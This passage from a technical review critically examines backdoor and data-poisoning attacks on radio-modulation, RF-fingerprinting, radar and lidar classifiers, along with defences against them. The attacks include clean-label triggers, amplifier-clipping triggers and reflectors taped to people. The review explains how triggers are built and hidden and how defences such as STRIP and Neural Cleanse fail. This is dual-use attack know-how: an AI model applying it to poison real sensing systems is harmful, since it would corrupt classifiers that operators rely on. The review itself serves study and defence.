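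Keeping the labels correct did not lower the attack's success rate much for modulations, and raised it slightly for radios. It required a larger trigger, with an NMSE about eight times as large for modulations and, at the first two positions, about 30 times as large for radios. The correct-label attack also needed more poisoned data to make the classifier misidentify radios. Its success rate passed 99% with 4% of the training set poisoned, whereas the label-changing attack reached a high, stable rate at about 1.4%. For modulations, 1.4% was enough for both attacks.

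Tang and colleagues consider a trigger inconspicuous if its NMSE is below 1, but this is a lenient standard. An NMSE of 0.091 is an average over the whole window, and the trigger occupies at most a tenth of it. The average squared change at the altered samples is therefore at least 0.91 of the signal's variance, so each sample typically moves by about 95% of the signal's standard deviation, compared with about 35% for modulations in the label-changing attack. The trigger with an NMSE of 0.091 also has about 90 times the energy of the noise in these recordings.

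Further tests removed the correct-label attack's two aids, a penalty on the trigger's size and suppression of the real features. With neither, the modulation trigger's NMSE was about 2. The size penalty alone reduced it to about 0.3, with success around 96%, and feature suppression alone reduced it to about 0.7. Using both gave the values in the table. The effect is surprisingly large for a change so much smaller than the noise, and the paper does not explain it.

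### The missing target label

The correct-label formula does not contain the target label t. With 24 modulations, the network can reduce A equally well by moving probability from the correct class to any of the other 23. The pseudocode also omits the target label from the inputs to the correct-label attack, although it includes one for the label-changing attack.

The poisoned signals cannot supply the missing information by belonging to the target class, as they usually do in clean-label attacks. If they did, y would equal t, and reducing A would teach the network that the trigger means "not t", the opposite of what the attacker wants. The formula makes sense only for signals from other classes, as in Tang and colleagues' example, where the signal is BPSK and the target label is QPSK. But even for those signals, it trains the network only to avoid a particular answer.

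Tang and colleagues nevertheless define success as the network outputting the target label. They report choosing three target labels at random and averaging the results, but never explain how training directs the network to those labels. An undirected attack would be unlikely to hit three randomly chosen targets nearly every time. The paper may omit a training step, or the researchers may have measured success differently from how they defined it. Until someone resolves this, the results are better evidence that the trigger causes errors than that the attacker can choose which error occurs.

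The formula also shows how much the attack depends on control of training. The backdoor comes from the altered loss, which penalises correct answers on triggered signals, much as a false label would. If the developer trained a network on the same poisoned file in the ordinary way, it would learn from the correct labels to classify signals correctly despite the trigger. The poisoned data alone would tend to protect against this attack.

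An attacker with this much control gains little from leaving the labels correct, because the loss calculation has to read them and the attacker could train on an altered copy. Similarly, an attacker who controls the receiver may not need a backdoor, since software that can rewrite samples before classification might also be able to rewrite the classifier's answer. Adding the trigger in the receiver also means that the channel doesn't distort it. The near-perfect success rates are therefore weak evidence of what an attacker who can only contribute recordings could achieve.

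### Wavelet-domain steganography

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Wavelet Domain Frequency Steganography Backdoor Attack for Misleading Automatic Modulation Classification*, hide a different trigger in each signal. They embed it in components produced by combining a wavelet transform with singular value decomposition. In its simplest form, a wavelet transform replaces two neighbouring values, such as 5 and 3, with their average, 4, and half their difference, 1. Singular value decomposition writes a table of numbers as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength. Because the change depends on the signal that carries it, the attacker must know the waveform in advance, as with AT-GAN.

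Zhang and colleagues report that this attack is more effective and less conspicuous than earlier ones and evades several defences. In their abstract, they describe the danger as manipulation of openly collected datasets, which suggests that the attacker supplies data but does not run the training.

It is less certain that this attack leaves the labels correct. Salmi and Bogucka call it a clean-label attack in their review of earlier work, but the original paper's abstract does not mention labels. The abstract also gives no poisoning rate, which matters because clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned data. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) makes this point about image classifiers in general and adds that even then, clean-label attacks succeed less often.

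### Radar and lidar

Published clean-label backdoor attacks on radar images or echoes are hard to find, and there may be none. In the closest experiment on radar data, Scharf and colleagues planted patterns in the MSTAR dataset, and a network learned them even though every label was correct.

That success is consistent with the difficulty described above, because Scharf and colleagues put a pattern in every training image, which made it a perfectly reliable guide to the vehicle type. An attacker who alters only a few images of one type gives the network a much less useful clue, since most images of that type lack the trigger.

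The closest attack on another ranging sensor is *Mirage* (2026), which targets lidar. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points, in which a detection network finds objects such as cars. The attacker alters the scene but not the annotations, and does not need to know how the network works internally. *Mirage* claims to be the first clean-label attack to cause a chosen misclassification under these conditions. Lidar point clouds have no speckle or carrier phase, so this result does not test the main difficulties of radar.

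### What a check of the labels can find

Checking labels can expose an attack that changes them if the inspector can independently determine the correct class. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give the example of a hateful tweet labelled as harmless, which a reader would immediately recognize as mislabelled. In a clean-label attack, the tweet would actually be harmless, so the reader would find nothing wrong.

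An analyst might notice a truck labelled as a tank in a clear SAR image. Wrong labels on radio signals are harder to spot, because few people could identify a modulation by looking at 128 noisy I/Q pairs, and nobody could tell apart two radios of the same model that way. The analyst would have to compare the labels with a record of what each transmitter sent or calculate statistics from the signals.

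Such a calculation can expose the rotation attack. Without noise, the average fourth power of the symbols' amplitude divided by the square of their average squared amplitude is 1 for 8PSK and 1.32 for 16QAM. Rotation does not change amplitude, so a rotated 16QAM signal labelled 8PSK still gives about 1.32. Huang, Liu and Wang also expect such statistics to reveal rotated signals with false labels. But a RadioML window contains only 8 to 16 symbols, so the result for a single example is rough, and noise makes it less reliable.

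An inspector can usually check only a sample of the data. If 1.4% of the labels are false, a random check of 200 examples has a 94% chance of including at least one false label. If 0.05% are false, the chance is about 10%. Labelers also make honest mistakes, so a single false label is weak evidence of an attack, but a cluster of false labels that all assign the same class is stronger evidence.

The check can't reveal the hidden backdoor, however many training examples the inspector looks at, because the poisoned signals labeled BPSK really are BPSK. It would also miss a backdoor in a pre-trained model of the kind described in *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting*, because the developer's own data can be clean.

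Tang and colleagues' correct-label attack passes the same check because the fault is in the training procedure. Retraining on the same file with an ordinary loss should therefore remove the fault. Retraining from the same pre-trained network would not help against the hidden backdoor, because the poisoned examples would still be in the file.

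## Triggers made by hardware, objects or transmissions

A physical trigger, such as distortion from a transmitter's electronics or a piece of metal in front of a radar, exists before the sensor records anything. In most of the attacks described so far, the researchers instead wrote the trigger into stored data.

Evidence for physical triggers varies in strength. In a simulation, researchers calculate what the hardware or object would do to the signal, so the result depends on the accuracy of their equations. In a laboratory recording, a real sensor picks up a real trigger, but the researchers choose the room and the distances and train the classifier themselves. A field demonstration would show a trigger working on a system trained and operated by someone else, in conditions the attacker did not control. There are several simulations and at least one laboratory study for radio and radar classifiers,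 but a published field demonstration is hard to find.

### Distortion from an overdriven amplifier

A transmitter's power amplifier flattens the peaks of a signal above some threshold, a distortion called clipping. Salmi and Bogucka used clipping as a trigger in a study they presented at a conference in 2025 and posted online in March 2026. In the same study, they repeated the rotation attack for comparison.

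The attacker finds samples whose amplitude is less than 10% below the amplifier's clipping threshold and raises them just above it. If the threshold is 1, a sample of 0.95 is raised slightly above 1 and the amplifier cuts it back to 1, so the transmitted value rises by 0.05. A sample of 0.5 does not change, and a sample of 1.2 comes out as 1 with or without the attack. The trigger is the resulting change in the amplifier's output.

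At a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 decibels, the amplifier attack succeeded about 95% of the time with 5% of the OFDM symbols poisoned, against 12% for the rotation attack and 15% for the fixed pattern of Vavilapalli and colleagues. With 5% poisoned, its success rate stayed above 92% from −8 to 10 decibels, and the network's accuracy on clean signals remained within about 2% of an unpoisoned network's.

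Salmi and Bogucka argue that physical poisoning is more practical than editing a dataset because security monitoring might detect the edits. But their attacker also changes the labels, which normally requires access to the dataset. The argument works better for an attacker who contributes recordings and states which modulation each one contains.

The whole experiment is simulated, including the amplifier, which cuts off any part of the signal above the threshold. Real amplifiers compress a signal more gradually, and their output can also depend on temperature and on the immediately preceding samples.

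### A second transmission

To use the backdoor, the attacker transmits the trigger over someone else's signal, as in the hidden backdoor attack. The attacker does not know exactly how the amplifier distorts signals, so they train a second neural network to imitate it, using measurements of the amplifier's inputs and outputs, and transmit that network's estimate of the trigger.

In a real attack, the trigger would arrive with its own delay, strength and phase, but the simulation adds it directly to the test signal. Salmi and Bogucka cite Davaslioglu and Sagduyu for the claim that fading does not affect triggers. That argument was about a trigger made by rotating the attacker's own signal, where the trigger and the signal share one channel, and it does not extend to two separate transmitters.

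A rough calculation suggests that the trigger is also too weak to explain the reported success rates. The simulated amplifier's threshold is about 1.4 times the signal's root-mean-square amplitude. The I and Q values of an OFDM signal are roughly Gaussian, so about 6% of samples, or about 10 of the 160 in each symbol, fall within the 10% band below the threshold. The trigger raises each of these samples by at most a tenth of the threshold, so it has less than a thousandth of the signal's power.

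At a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 decibels, the noise then has roughly 300 times the trigger's power, and at −8 decibels it has more than 10,000 times. Combining all 160 samples can improve the trigger-to-noise ratio by a factor of at most 160, so at −8 decibels the noise would still be more than 60 times as strong as the trigger. A network should not be able to recognise such a weak trigger 92% of the time.

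The simulated attacker may have used a stronger trigger than the description implies, or the network may have assigned the target label for some other reason. Salmi and Bogucka do not report the power of the second transmission or how often an unpoisoned network gives triggered signals the target label.

### A trigger placed with SHAP

The explanation-guided attack that Salmi and Bogucka posted in March 2026 adds its trigger to the signal before transmission, so both pass through the same simulated channel. It uses SHAP to choose the trigger's position, just as the attack on RF fingerprinting uses LIME. SHAP replaces random parts of the signal with pieces of other signals. For each part, it measures how much the target label's score changes when that part is replaced, and averages the change over many random combinations.

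This requires a trained network, but the attacker has to poison the data before the victim trains one. The attacker would therefore need a substitute network, which the paper does not describe.

The simulation gives each symbol a random carrier phase anywhere on the circle, a condition under which a rotation trigger cannot work. The attacker's answer is to define the trigger relative to the signal around it. If the samples in a window have an average phase of 40°, the attacker rotates them by −40°, adds the trigger and rotates the result back. A channel that then turns everything by another 110° leaves the trigger at the same angle to its neighbours. (The formula for poisoning the data omits the step of rotating back, although the text says that the original phase must be taken into account.)

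The table gives attack success rates against a convolutional network. Of the earlier attacks, Li and colleagues' uses randomly placed noise and Vavilapalli and colleagues' uses a fixed pattern.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Random noise | Fixed pattern | Explanation-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 dB | 22.7% | 41.4% | 68.7% |
| −4 dB | 39.3% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
| 8 dB | 65.1% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| 16 dB | 73.6% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

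The new attack's advantage over the fixed pattern is almost entirely at low signal-to-noise ratios. At 8 and 16 decibels, the two are about equally successful.

The figure for −16 decibels is also the hardest to believe. The noise there has 40 times the signal's power, and the trigger has at most 3.2% of the signal's power within its window. Even if the network combines a window of 64 samples, the noise still has about 20 times the trigger's power. Repeating the trigger in several of each example's 14 symbols would help, but the paper does not report how many symbols carry it.

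A simpler explanation, as with the rotation attack in heavy noise, is that the network gives the target label to many noisy signals, with or without the trigger. Salmi and Bogucka do not report how often it gives that label to signals without the trigger.

### What the 4% measures

Salmi and Bogucka give the poisoning rate as about 4%, which they calculate by dividing a window size of 20 by 512 samples. But 20 appears to be the number of windows in a symbol, since the paper doesn't use a window size of 20 anywhere else. Each symbol has 512 samples plus a cyclic prefix of 128, a copy of the symbol's end placed in front to protect it from echoes. The attacker divides these 640 samples into 20 windows of 32 samples or 10 windows of 64.

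At the stated lengths, one window is 5% or 10% of the 640 samples, not 4%. Leaving the prefix out of the total raises the share to 6.25% or 12.5%.

More importantly, all of these rates measure how much of a signal the attacker alters, not how many of the training signals. If an attacker changes one window of 32 samples in every training signal, the share of altered samples is 5%, but the attacker has poisoned the entire training set. The paper defines a second rate, the share of symbols that carry the trigger, but never gives its value, so the results do not show how many training examples the attacker has to alter.

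This also prevents a direct comparison with the amplifier attack, whose 5% is a share of symbols. At 8 decibels, the amplifier attack succeeded about 95% of the time and the explanation-guided attack 79.4%, but the explanation-guided attack may have poisoned a larger or smaller share of the training data. The amplifier study used 10,000 symbols with 128 subcarriers each, while the explanation-guided study used 100,000 examples, 512 subcarriers and an amplifier that compresses more gradually. The explanation-guided trigger also passes through the simulated channel, whereas the amplifier study adds its trigger directly to the test signal. Running both attacks in one simulation, with the same number of poisoned symbols, would give a usable comparison.

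### Metal reflectors and a millimetre-wave radar

The laboratory evidence comes from Bi, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*. They used a 76 to 81 GHz radar, with a wavelength just under 4 mm, to recognise hand movements. The trigger was a square of aluminium sheet taped to the person making the movement.

The radar transmits pulses of rising frequency and compares each echo with the signal it is sending. The frequency difference gives the distance of whatever reflected the pulse, and differences between the signals at the receiving antennas give its direction. The system turns each movement into 32 successive frames, each a map of echo strength by distance and angle. A convolutional network extracts features from each frame, and a recurrent network classifies the sequence.

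Three people made six movements in a dormitory hallway: push, pull, swipe left, swipe right, and turning the hand clockwise and anticlockwise. They stood at 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 m from the radar, directly in front of it and 30° to either side. This gave 8,640 recordings, and a network trained on clean data had an accuracy of 99.42%.

Bi and colleagues then recorded movements with the reflector in a classroom, at the same distances and angles. In each poisoned example, they altered 8 of the 32 frames and assigned the target label. The next table shows averages over 30 training runs with an injection rate of 0.4 and a 4 × 4 inch reflector. The third column includes every wrong answer, including the target label.

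| Movement and target label | Attack success | Any wrong label | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, labelled pull | Over 80% | About 90% | About 95% |
| Swipe left, labelled swipe right | Over 80% | About 90% | About 90% |
| Push, labelled swipe right | Over 60% | About 85% | Over 90% |
| Push, labelled anticlockwise turn | Over 70% | About 90% | Over 90% |

The reflector usually caused an error, but the attacker had less control over which wrong label resulted. The attack worked best when the two movements followed similar paths in opposite directions. When the paths differed, a larger share of the errors were labels the attacker had not chosen.

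A 2 × 2 inch reflector worked about as well as the larger one, and hiding the reflector under clothing lowered the success rate only from 84% to 82%. Position and timing mattered more. Placing the reflector somewhere less favourable, such as on the leg, reduced success to 66%. Poisoning the first eight frames instead of the eight most influential ones reduced it to 57%, and the two changes together reduced it to 48%.

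Bi and colleagues also tested the attack at positions that were not in the training data. At 1.6 m, it succeeded every time at seven angles from −30° to 30°, four of which were new. Directly in front of the radar, it worked at most distances between 0.8 and 2 m. These tests used the best of the trained networks, so the success rates may be higher than usual, and they did not cover distances beyond 2 m.

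### Recorded triggers in edited examples

Bi and colleagues poisoned training recordings by replacing some of their frames with frames containing real echoes from the reflector. For each movement and position, they recorded nine performances with the reflector, took the replacement frames from one, and kept the other eight for testing.

If that ninth performance came from the classroom, the new frames differed from the hallway frames around them in both the room and the reflector. The network may have learned to associate the classroom with the target label, and the triggered test recordings also came from the classroom. The system reduces this risk by removing much of the background from each frame. The lower success with the reflector on the leg also suggests that the reflector contributes. Classroom recordings without a reflector would separate the two effects, but Bi and colleagues do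 not report any. They also do not report how an unpoisoned network classifies someone wearing the reflector.

It is also unclear whether the injection rate of 0.4 is a share of the recordings of one movement or of the whole training set. In the first case, the attacker has altered about 7% of the training set. In the second, the attacker has altered 40%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's assumption that only a small portion of the samples is poisoned.

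The study is still stronger evidence than the amplifier simulation in one respect, because a real radar picked up the trigger in a room not used to collect the original training data, and the trigger survived the radar's processing often enough to change the classifier's output. A field demonstration would also need an operator who collected the data, accepted the attacker's recordings and trained the network independently.

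### How hard it is to plan a change in a SAR image

No comparable recordings exist for SAR. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, reviewed physical attacks on SAR classifiers and found that nobody had demonstrated one outside a simulation. These were evasion attacks, so they don't show whether a network would learn a trigger, only how difficult it is to make a planned change to a radar image by placing objects on the ground.

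One difficulty is the interference between echoes that also causes speckle. If two echoes in the same pixel each have an amplitude of 1, their sum can be anything from 0 to 2, depending on their phases. MSTAR's radar used a band that includes 10 GHz, where the wavelength is 3 cm. Moving a reflector 7.5 mm closer to the radar shortens the round trip by half a wavelength, enough to change the sum from 2 to 0. The phase matters much less for a very bright reflector, since amplitudes of 10 and 1 give a sum between 9 and 11. A bright spot is therefore fairly predictable, but a faint pattern like those Zeng and colleagues searched for by altering pixels is not.

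Researchers disagree about which methods are physically realistic. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, replaced arbitrary pixel changes with simulated reflecting objects. They used the attributed scattering centre model, which calculates an object's contribution to the image from seven numbers, including its position, length and orientation. One object caused errors in 53.7% of images, two in 77.1% and three in 87.2%, averaged over eight networks.

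The search could put these objects in the vehicle's radar shadow. In *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) objected that little of the radar's signal reaches the shadow, so an object there would hardly appear in the image. The shadow also moves when the radar's viewing direction changes. Their own attack, which allows objects only on the vehicle, had a higher success rate than the earlier method on 100 MSTAR images, but they deleted the earlier method's objects that were off the vehicle. The comparison shows how much the earlier method depended on unrealistic positions, not which attack would work better in practice. Ye and colleagues also added the objects' image directly to the greyscale picture of the vehicle, which ignores the relative phase of the echoes.

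Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *SAR-AE-SFP*, called attacks based on the scattering model "pseudo physics" because they start from a single finished image. Their own attack changes how strongly each surface of a three-dimensional vehicle model reflects, then calculates the image with RaySAR, a program that traces the radar's rays. Ray tracing accounts for repeated reflections and for parts of the vehicle that hide others. But the result is still a simulation, and building it physically would require a material with the right reflectivity for each of thousands of surfaces. Lemeire and colleagues note that RaySAR needs data on material properties, little of which is available.

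The simulated effect also varied with the type of vehicle. Against one network, the attack by Cui and colleagues reduced accuracy on the 2S1, a self-propelled gun, from 100% to 2.78%, but caused no errors on the BTR-60, an armoured personnel carrier.

Lemeire and colleagues dropped another assumption, that the attacker knows the radar's viewing angle. They simulated corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates at right angles. Each reflector returns a strong echo over about 90° of horizontal viewing angle, so four can cover the full circle. Using four reflectors, an attacker who had full knowledge of the network but did not know the viewing angle caused errors in 69.1% of cases. The simulation adds the reflectors' echoes to those of the original scene. It ignores signals that bounce between a reflector and the vehicle, and it does not account for reflectors hiding parts of the vehicle.

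The dispute matters for the 2025 paper *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in SAR Target Recognition with ASCM-Based Physically Realizable Triggers* because it bases its triggers on the attributed scattering centre model (ASCM). Using this model makes a trigger more plausible than an arbitrary block of pixels, but it does not show that an object on the ground would produce the same image.

A backdoor might need less precision than an evasion attack. If the training images contain a real reflector, the network can learn whatever echo it produces, so the attacker doesn't have to calculate that echo in advance. The echo would still have to look similar when the classifier is in use, when the radar may view the reflector from another direction. When Cui and colleagues tested one set of altered surfaces on a T-72 tank from all sides, the average success rate was 84.17% for horizontal viewing angles between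 0° and 59°, but 48.00% between 120° and 179°.

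## Tests of defences

Checking labels catches only some poisoned data, so researchers have also looked for backdoors in the network's internal responses and behaviour. Most of these methods come from image classification, and they differ in what the defender must have. The table is based partly on a comparison in *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests defences on images, text and audio.

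| Method | What the defender does | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random phase rotation | Alters the signals before training | Training data, control of training |
| Outlier statistics | Looks for unusual internal responses | Suspect data, the trained network |
| Activation clustering | Groups examples by internal response | Suspect data, the trained network |
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a possible trigger for each class | The network's weights, some clean examples |
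| STRIP | Mixes each incoming signal with clean ones | The network's outputs, some clean examples |
| Fine-pruning | Removes idle units, then retrains | The network's weights, some clean examples |

These requirements rule out some methods in some scenarios. In *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification via Stealthy Trigger*, Tang and colleagues assume that an outside company poisons its own copy of the developer's data. The developer has only the clean originals, so clustering them would reveal nothing. However, the developer could run Neural Cleanse on the network the company returns.

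### Random phase rotation

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tried random rotations as a defence but judged the method a failure because it cut clean accuracy from 80% to 52% or 37%. They do not report the attack success rate after the rotations, so it is unclear whether the trigger still worked. Random angles spread over the full circle should disable it, as an unknown carrier phase does. A defender could instead estimate each signal's phase and rotate the signal to a common reference. That would cancel a 20° trigger and might reduce accuracy less, but they did not test it. Neither method would stop a trigger that adds values to the signal.

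### Outlier statistics

The same study tried a measure based on the median absolute deviation (MAD). The defender finds the median of a set of values, measures how far each value lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a value x is

|x − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. For the values 8, 38, 40, 41 and 43, the median is 40, the distances from it are 32, 2, 0, 1 and 3, and the MAD is 2. The value 8 has an index of 10.8, far above the usual threshold of 2, while 43 has an index of 1.0.

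Davaslioglu and Sagduyu applied the measure to the responses of the network's last hidden layer. It separated clean from poisoned examples better as the number of poisoned examples rose. They show results for 48 and 480 poisoned examples per label. With 48, the difference was not statistically significant. Few attackers could plant 480, which is 60% by their count.

Tang and colleagues nevertheless say that existing outlier detection can easily find the rotation trigger, because rotated samples stand out from normal ones. They do not test this claim, and the 2019 result is evidence against it when the attacker poisons few examples.

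### Activation clustering

Activation clustering compares a network's internal responses to signals that it gives the same label, since these responses may differ when the label depends on different features of the signals. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the last hidden layer's response to every example with a given label, and compresses these responses to a few dimensions. A clustering algorithm then splits them into groups. If a small group is separate from the rest, the network may be recognising a trigger in those examples.

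Davaslioglu and Sagduyu compressed the responses with t-SNE, which keeps similar examples close together on a two- or three-dimensional map. With 80 poisoned examples, they then told clean from poisoned with more than 98% accuracy. But they drew the boundary with a support vector machine, which learns from examples already marked as clean or poisoned. A defender who already knew which examples were poisoned could delete them. The result is encouraging because it shows that the two groups were separable, but it doesn't show that a defender without that knowledge would have found the boundary.

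The accuracy figure also needs a baseline, because calling every example clean would be 90% accurate if 80 of 800 examples were poisoned. The outlier test used 48 and 480 poisoned examples, so the two methods were not tested on the same task.

Salmi and Bogucka used a version that needs no marks. In their test of the amplifier attack, an algorithm called K-means grouped the responses, and they calculated the silhouette score of the groups. For one example, this is

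(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to members of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 2 and b is 2.15, the score is 0.07. That is the average they obtained, against the 0.4 or more they expected from a successful detection.

The researchers pooled clean and triggered test signals and do not report examining each label separately. The pool contained eleven modulations, and the differences between them could easily hide the difference a trigger makes. The low score is therefore weak evidence that the trigger evades the usual form of clustering, which is done separately for each label.

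### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse does not need the training data. For each class c, the defender searches for a small trigger T that makes the network assign clean inputs to c. In its simplest form, the search minimises

E ℓ(f(x + T; θ), c) + λ‖T‖₁

where ‖T‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes that T makes and λ sets how strongly the search favours small triggers. A backdoor should act as a shortcut, so the target label should need a much smaller trigger than other classes. If the five values in the example above were trigger sizes for five classes, the first class would be the suspect.

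The threshold of 2 gives some false alarms. If the trigger sizes for eleven unpoisoned classes were independent and normally distributed, at least one would fall that far below the median about 22% of the time.

Missed backdoors are a larger problem. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) found that the search often returns a pattern that would fool any network. On CIFAR-10, one reconstructed "trigger" looked like an aeroplane and made the network output "aeroplane", although no attacker had planted it. Such patterns exist for clean classes too, so the target label no longer stands out. An attacker can also choose a trigger with a large ‖T‖₁, such as a natural-looking reflection that changes many pixels.

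In the amplifier study, Salmi and Bogucka report an anomaly index between 0.92 and 1.13 for every modulation. This cannot be the standard index, which measures how far each class's trigger size is from the median. With eleven classes, the median is one of the trigger sizes, so at least one class must score 0. They may have used another formula or left some values out. They attribute the low scores to amplifier distortion, which they say an added pattern cannot approximate, but their attacker activates the backdoor by adding a pattern to the signal. A better explanation might be that the attacker picks a different pattern at random for each signal.

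### STRIP

STRIP checks inputs while the classifier is in use. The defender mixes an incoming signal with several clean ones and records the network's predictions. A normal signal should lose its identity in the mixing, so the predictions vary. A strong trigger should survive, so the predictions stay at the target label. The defender measures the variation by entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of class k. If the network always gives one answer with certainty, H is 0. If it spreads its probability evenly over eleven classes, H is 2.40. Low entropy is therefore the warning sign.

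For the amplifier attack, the average entropy was 1.83 for clean signals and 1.81 for triggered ones. With natural logarithms, 1.83 corresponds to predictions spread evenly over about six modulations. The mixing appears to have destroyed the trigger along with the signal. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, entropies were mostly between 0 and 0.4, so the network usually assigned one answer a probability close to 90% or higher. The mixing in those tests seems to have been too weak to disturb even normal signals.

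STRIP detected nothing in either study, though perhaps for opposite reasons. Neither study reports trying a range of mixing strengths, which a defender could do using only clean signals. Some triggers may defeat STRIP at any strength. For example, when the trigger is a rotation, mixing in unrotated signals dilutes the rotation that the network is supposed to recognise.

### Fine-pruning and fine-tuning

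A network may respond to a trigger with units that are barely active on clean inputs. In fine-pruning, the defender runs clean examples through the network, records each unit's average response, and removes the least active units until accuracy on clean data starts to fall. Further training on clean data, called fine-tuning, then recovers some of the lost accuracy. The method fails if the same units respond to both the trigger and ordinary signals.

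Salmi and Bogucka's review lists two radio studies that discuss fine-pruning: the wavelet attack by Zhang and colleagues and the journal version of the explanation-guided fingerprinting attack. It gives no scores. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* leaves fine-pruning out because it can reduce the network's accuracy. The study tests fine-tuning alone, updating various shares of the weights on clean data. In most cases, triggered signals still produced wrong answers, though they did so slightly less often for one small network once the defender updated 60% of its weights.

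That study also tried an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats examples that separate after few splits as outliers. On the ORACLE dataset, adding triggers raised the share of outliers by 6.4 percentage points. On the other four datasets, the change ranged from a fall of 4.7 points to a rise of 1.8, which is too inconsistent to detect triggers reliably.

### Radio scores side by side

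The table lists the published scores. The figures for random noise, the fixed pattern and the explanation-guided trigger come from a single comparison that Salmi and Bogucka posted in March 2026. "Gap" is the difference in STRIP entropy, and the percentage after it is their "detection confidence".

| Attack | Neural Cleanse (threshold 2) | STRIP | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | – | – | Over 98% accuracy, using marked examples |
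| Random noise | 1.1 | Gap 0.05, 60% | 29.3% detected |
| Fixed pattern | 2.6 | Gap 0.8, 95% | 72.2% detected |
| Explanation-guided | 0.92 to 1.13 | Gap 0.02, 54% | 8.15% detected |
| Amplifier | 0.92 to 1.13 | Gap 0.02, under 54% | Silhouette 0.07 |
| Tang and colleagues, labels changed or kept | Below 2 | No clear gap | – |
| Pre-trained fingerprinting model | – | Gap under 0.01 in 40 of 45 cases | – |

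(For the pre-trained model, the gap is between a backdoored and a clean network. In Salmi and Bogucka's tests, it is between clean and triggered signals.)

The fixed pattern by Vavilapalli and colleagues is the only trigger that all three methods caught, and it is also the one that best fits the methods' assumptions. Neural Cleanse searches for a single added pattern, such as this one. The random-noise trigger changes position, and the explanation-guided trigger is meant to rotate with the phase of the surrounding signal, so no single pattern reproduces either.

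The clustering percentages are hard to interpret without false-alarm rates, which are not given. A method that flagged 30% of all signals at random would detect about 30% of the triggered ones, so the 29.3% for random noise could be a partial success or no success at all.

The amplifier and explanation-guided attacks also have the same Neural Cleanse range and practically the same STRIP results, which is odd because their simulations and triggers were very different. The match may be a coincidence, or figures from one study may have ended up in the other. Until Salmi and Bogucka explain it, the two rows should not count as separate confirmations.

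### Why the results disagree

The 98% from 2019 is the accuracy of a classifier that had seen marked examples, while the 8.15% from 2026 is a detection rate obtained without such examples. The triggers, simulated channels and poisoning rates also differ, and the share of poisoned training examples in the 2026 comparison is unknown.

Every score in the table comes from researchers who had designed an attack, and in all the later studies a failed defence supports their claim that the attack is stealthy. The researchers chose the defences and the settings, and in the March 2026 comparison they also reimplemented the rival attacks. This does not make the scores wrong, but the researchers had no reason to tune a defence until it worked.

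Lukas and Kerschbaum describe a fairer procedure. The defender poisons some trusted data with a known trigger, trains a network on it and picks the defence settings that work best against that trigger. The defender then uses the same settings against every other attack. A radio study could do this with an ordinary fixed pattern as the known trigger.

These defences have been independently evaluated on other kinds of data. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined 183 defence papers and ran more than 3,000 experiments on images. The defences' effectiveness varied substantially with the setup. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and few had been tested against attacks with correct labels or attackers who knew about the defence. When Abad and colleagues repeated some tests with harder datasets and stealthier attacks, the defences performed well below the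 published claims.

Speech is closer to radio than photographs are, because a speech recording is also a series of samples. Yu and colleagues poisoned 10% of a set of spoken commands and tested four attacks against a small convolutional network. If 10% of the tested recordings carried a trigger, the published accuracy and recall imply that clustering flagged poisoned and clean recordings at the same rate, about 32%. STRIP was also close to chance for all four attacks. These results contradict Yu and colleagues' description of both defences as promising across all types of data.

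However, when Yu and colleagues made a quarter of the labels wrong, STRIP caught 86% of the recordings poisoned by one attack, UltraSonic, with few false alarms. The wrong labels are unlikely to explain such a large gain, so STRIP may be very sensitive to details of the setup. Neural Cleanse did not run on speech without modification because it requires inputs of a certain size.

The removal methods did better. Each pair of numbers below gives attack success rate, then clean accuracy.

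| Speech attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 95.6%, 89.6% | 1.3%, 71.9% | 0.3%, 91.0% |
| DABA | 91.9%, 88.6% | 0.7%, 50.6% | 31.4%, 90.7% |
| GIS | 93.6%, 89.7% | 5.2%, 66.2% | 1.6%, 90.6% |
| UltraSonic | 92.0%, 87.7% | 58.4%, 39.4% | 0.3%, 89.3% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by 18 to 48 percentage points, which supports the fingerprinting study's reason for avoiding it. Fine-tuning did not lower clean accuracy, and it usually stopped the trigger from producing the attacker's chosen answer. But it did not always restore the correct answer. After fine-tuning, the network correctly classified only 17% of recordings with the GIS trigger. A repaired network can therefore have a low attack success rate and still misclassify recordings that contain the trigger.

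### Newer defences

Defences designed for particular sensor data have begun to appear. Hou and colleagues found that general-purpose defences lose much of their effect in shared training on radar images, and their defence, NADAFD, protects that kind of training. TimeGuard protects forecasting models. A comparable defence for radio signals from 2025 or 2026 is hard to find, and Salmi and Bogucka leave one for future work.

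*SCR* (2026), a general method, looks for poisoned training images without knowing the trigger, the target label or whether an attack has taken place. It requires all the training data, control over training and a small set of clean, correctly labelled examples. A radio developer could collect the clean examples by recording known transmitters, but someone who downloads a finished model would not have the training data or control over training.

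### Stealth against robustness

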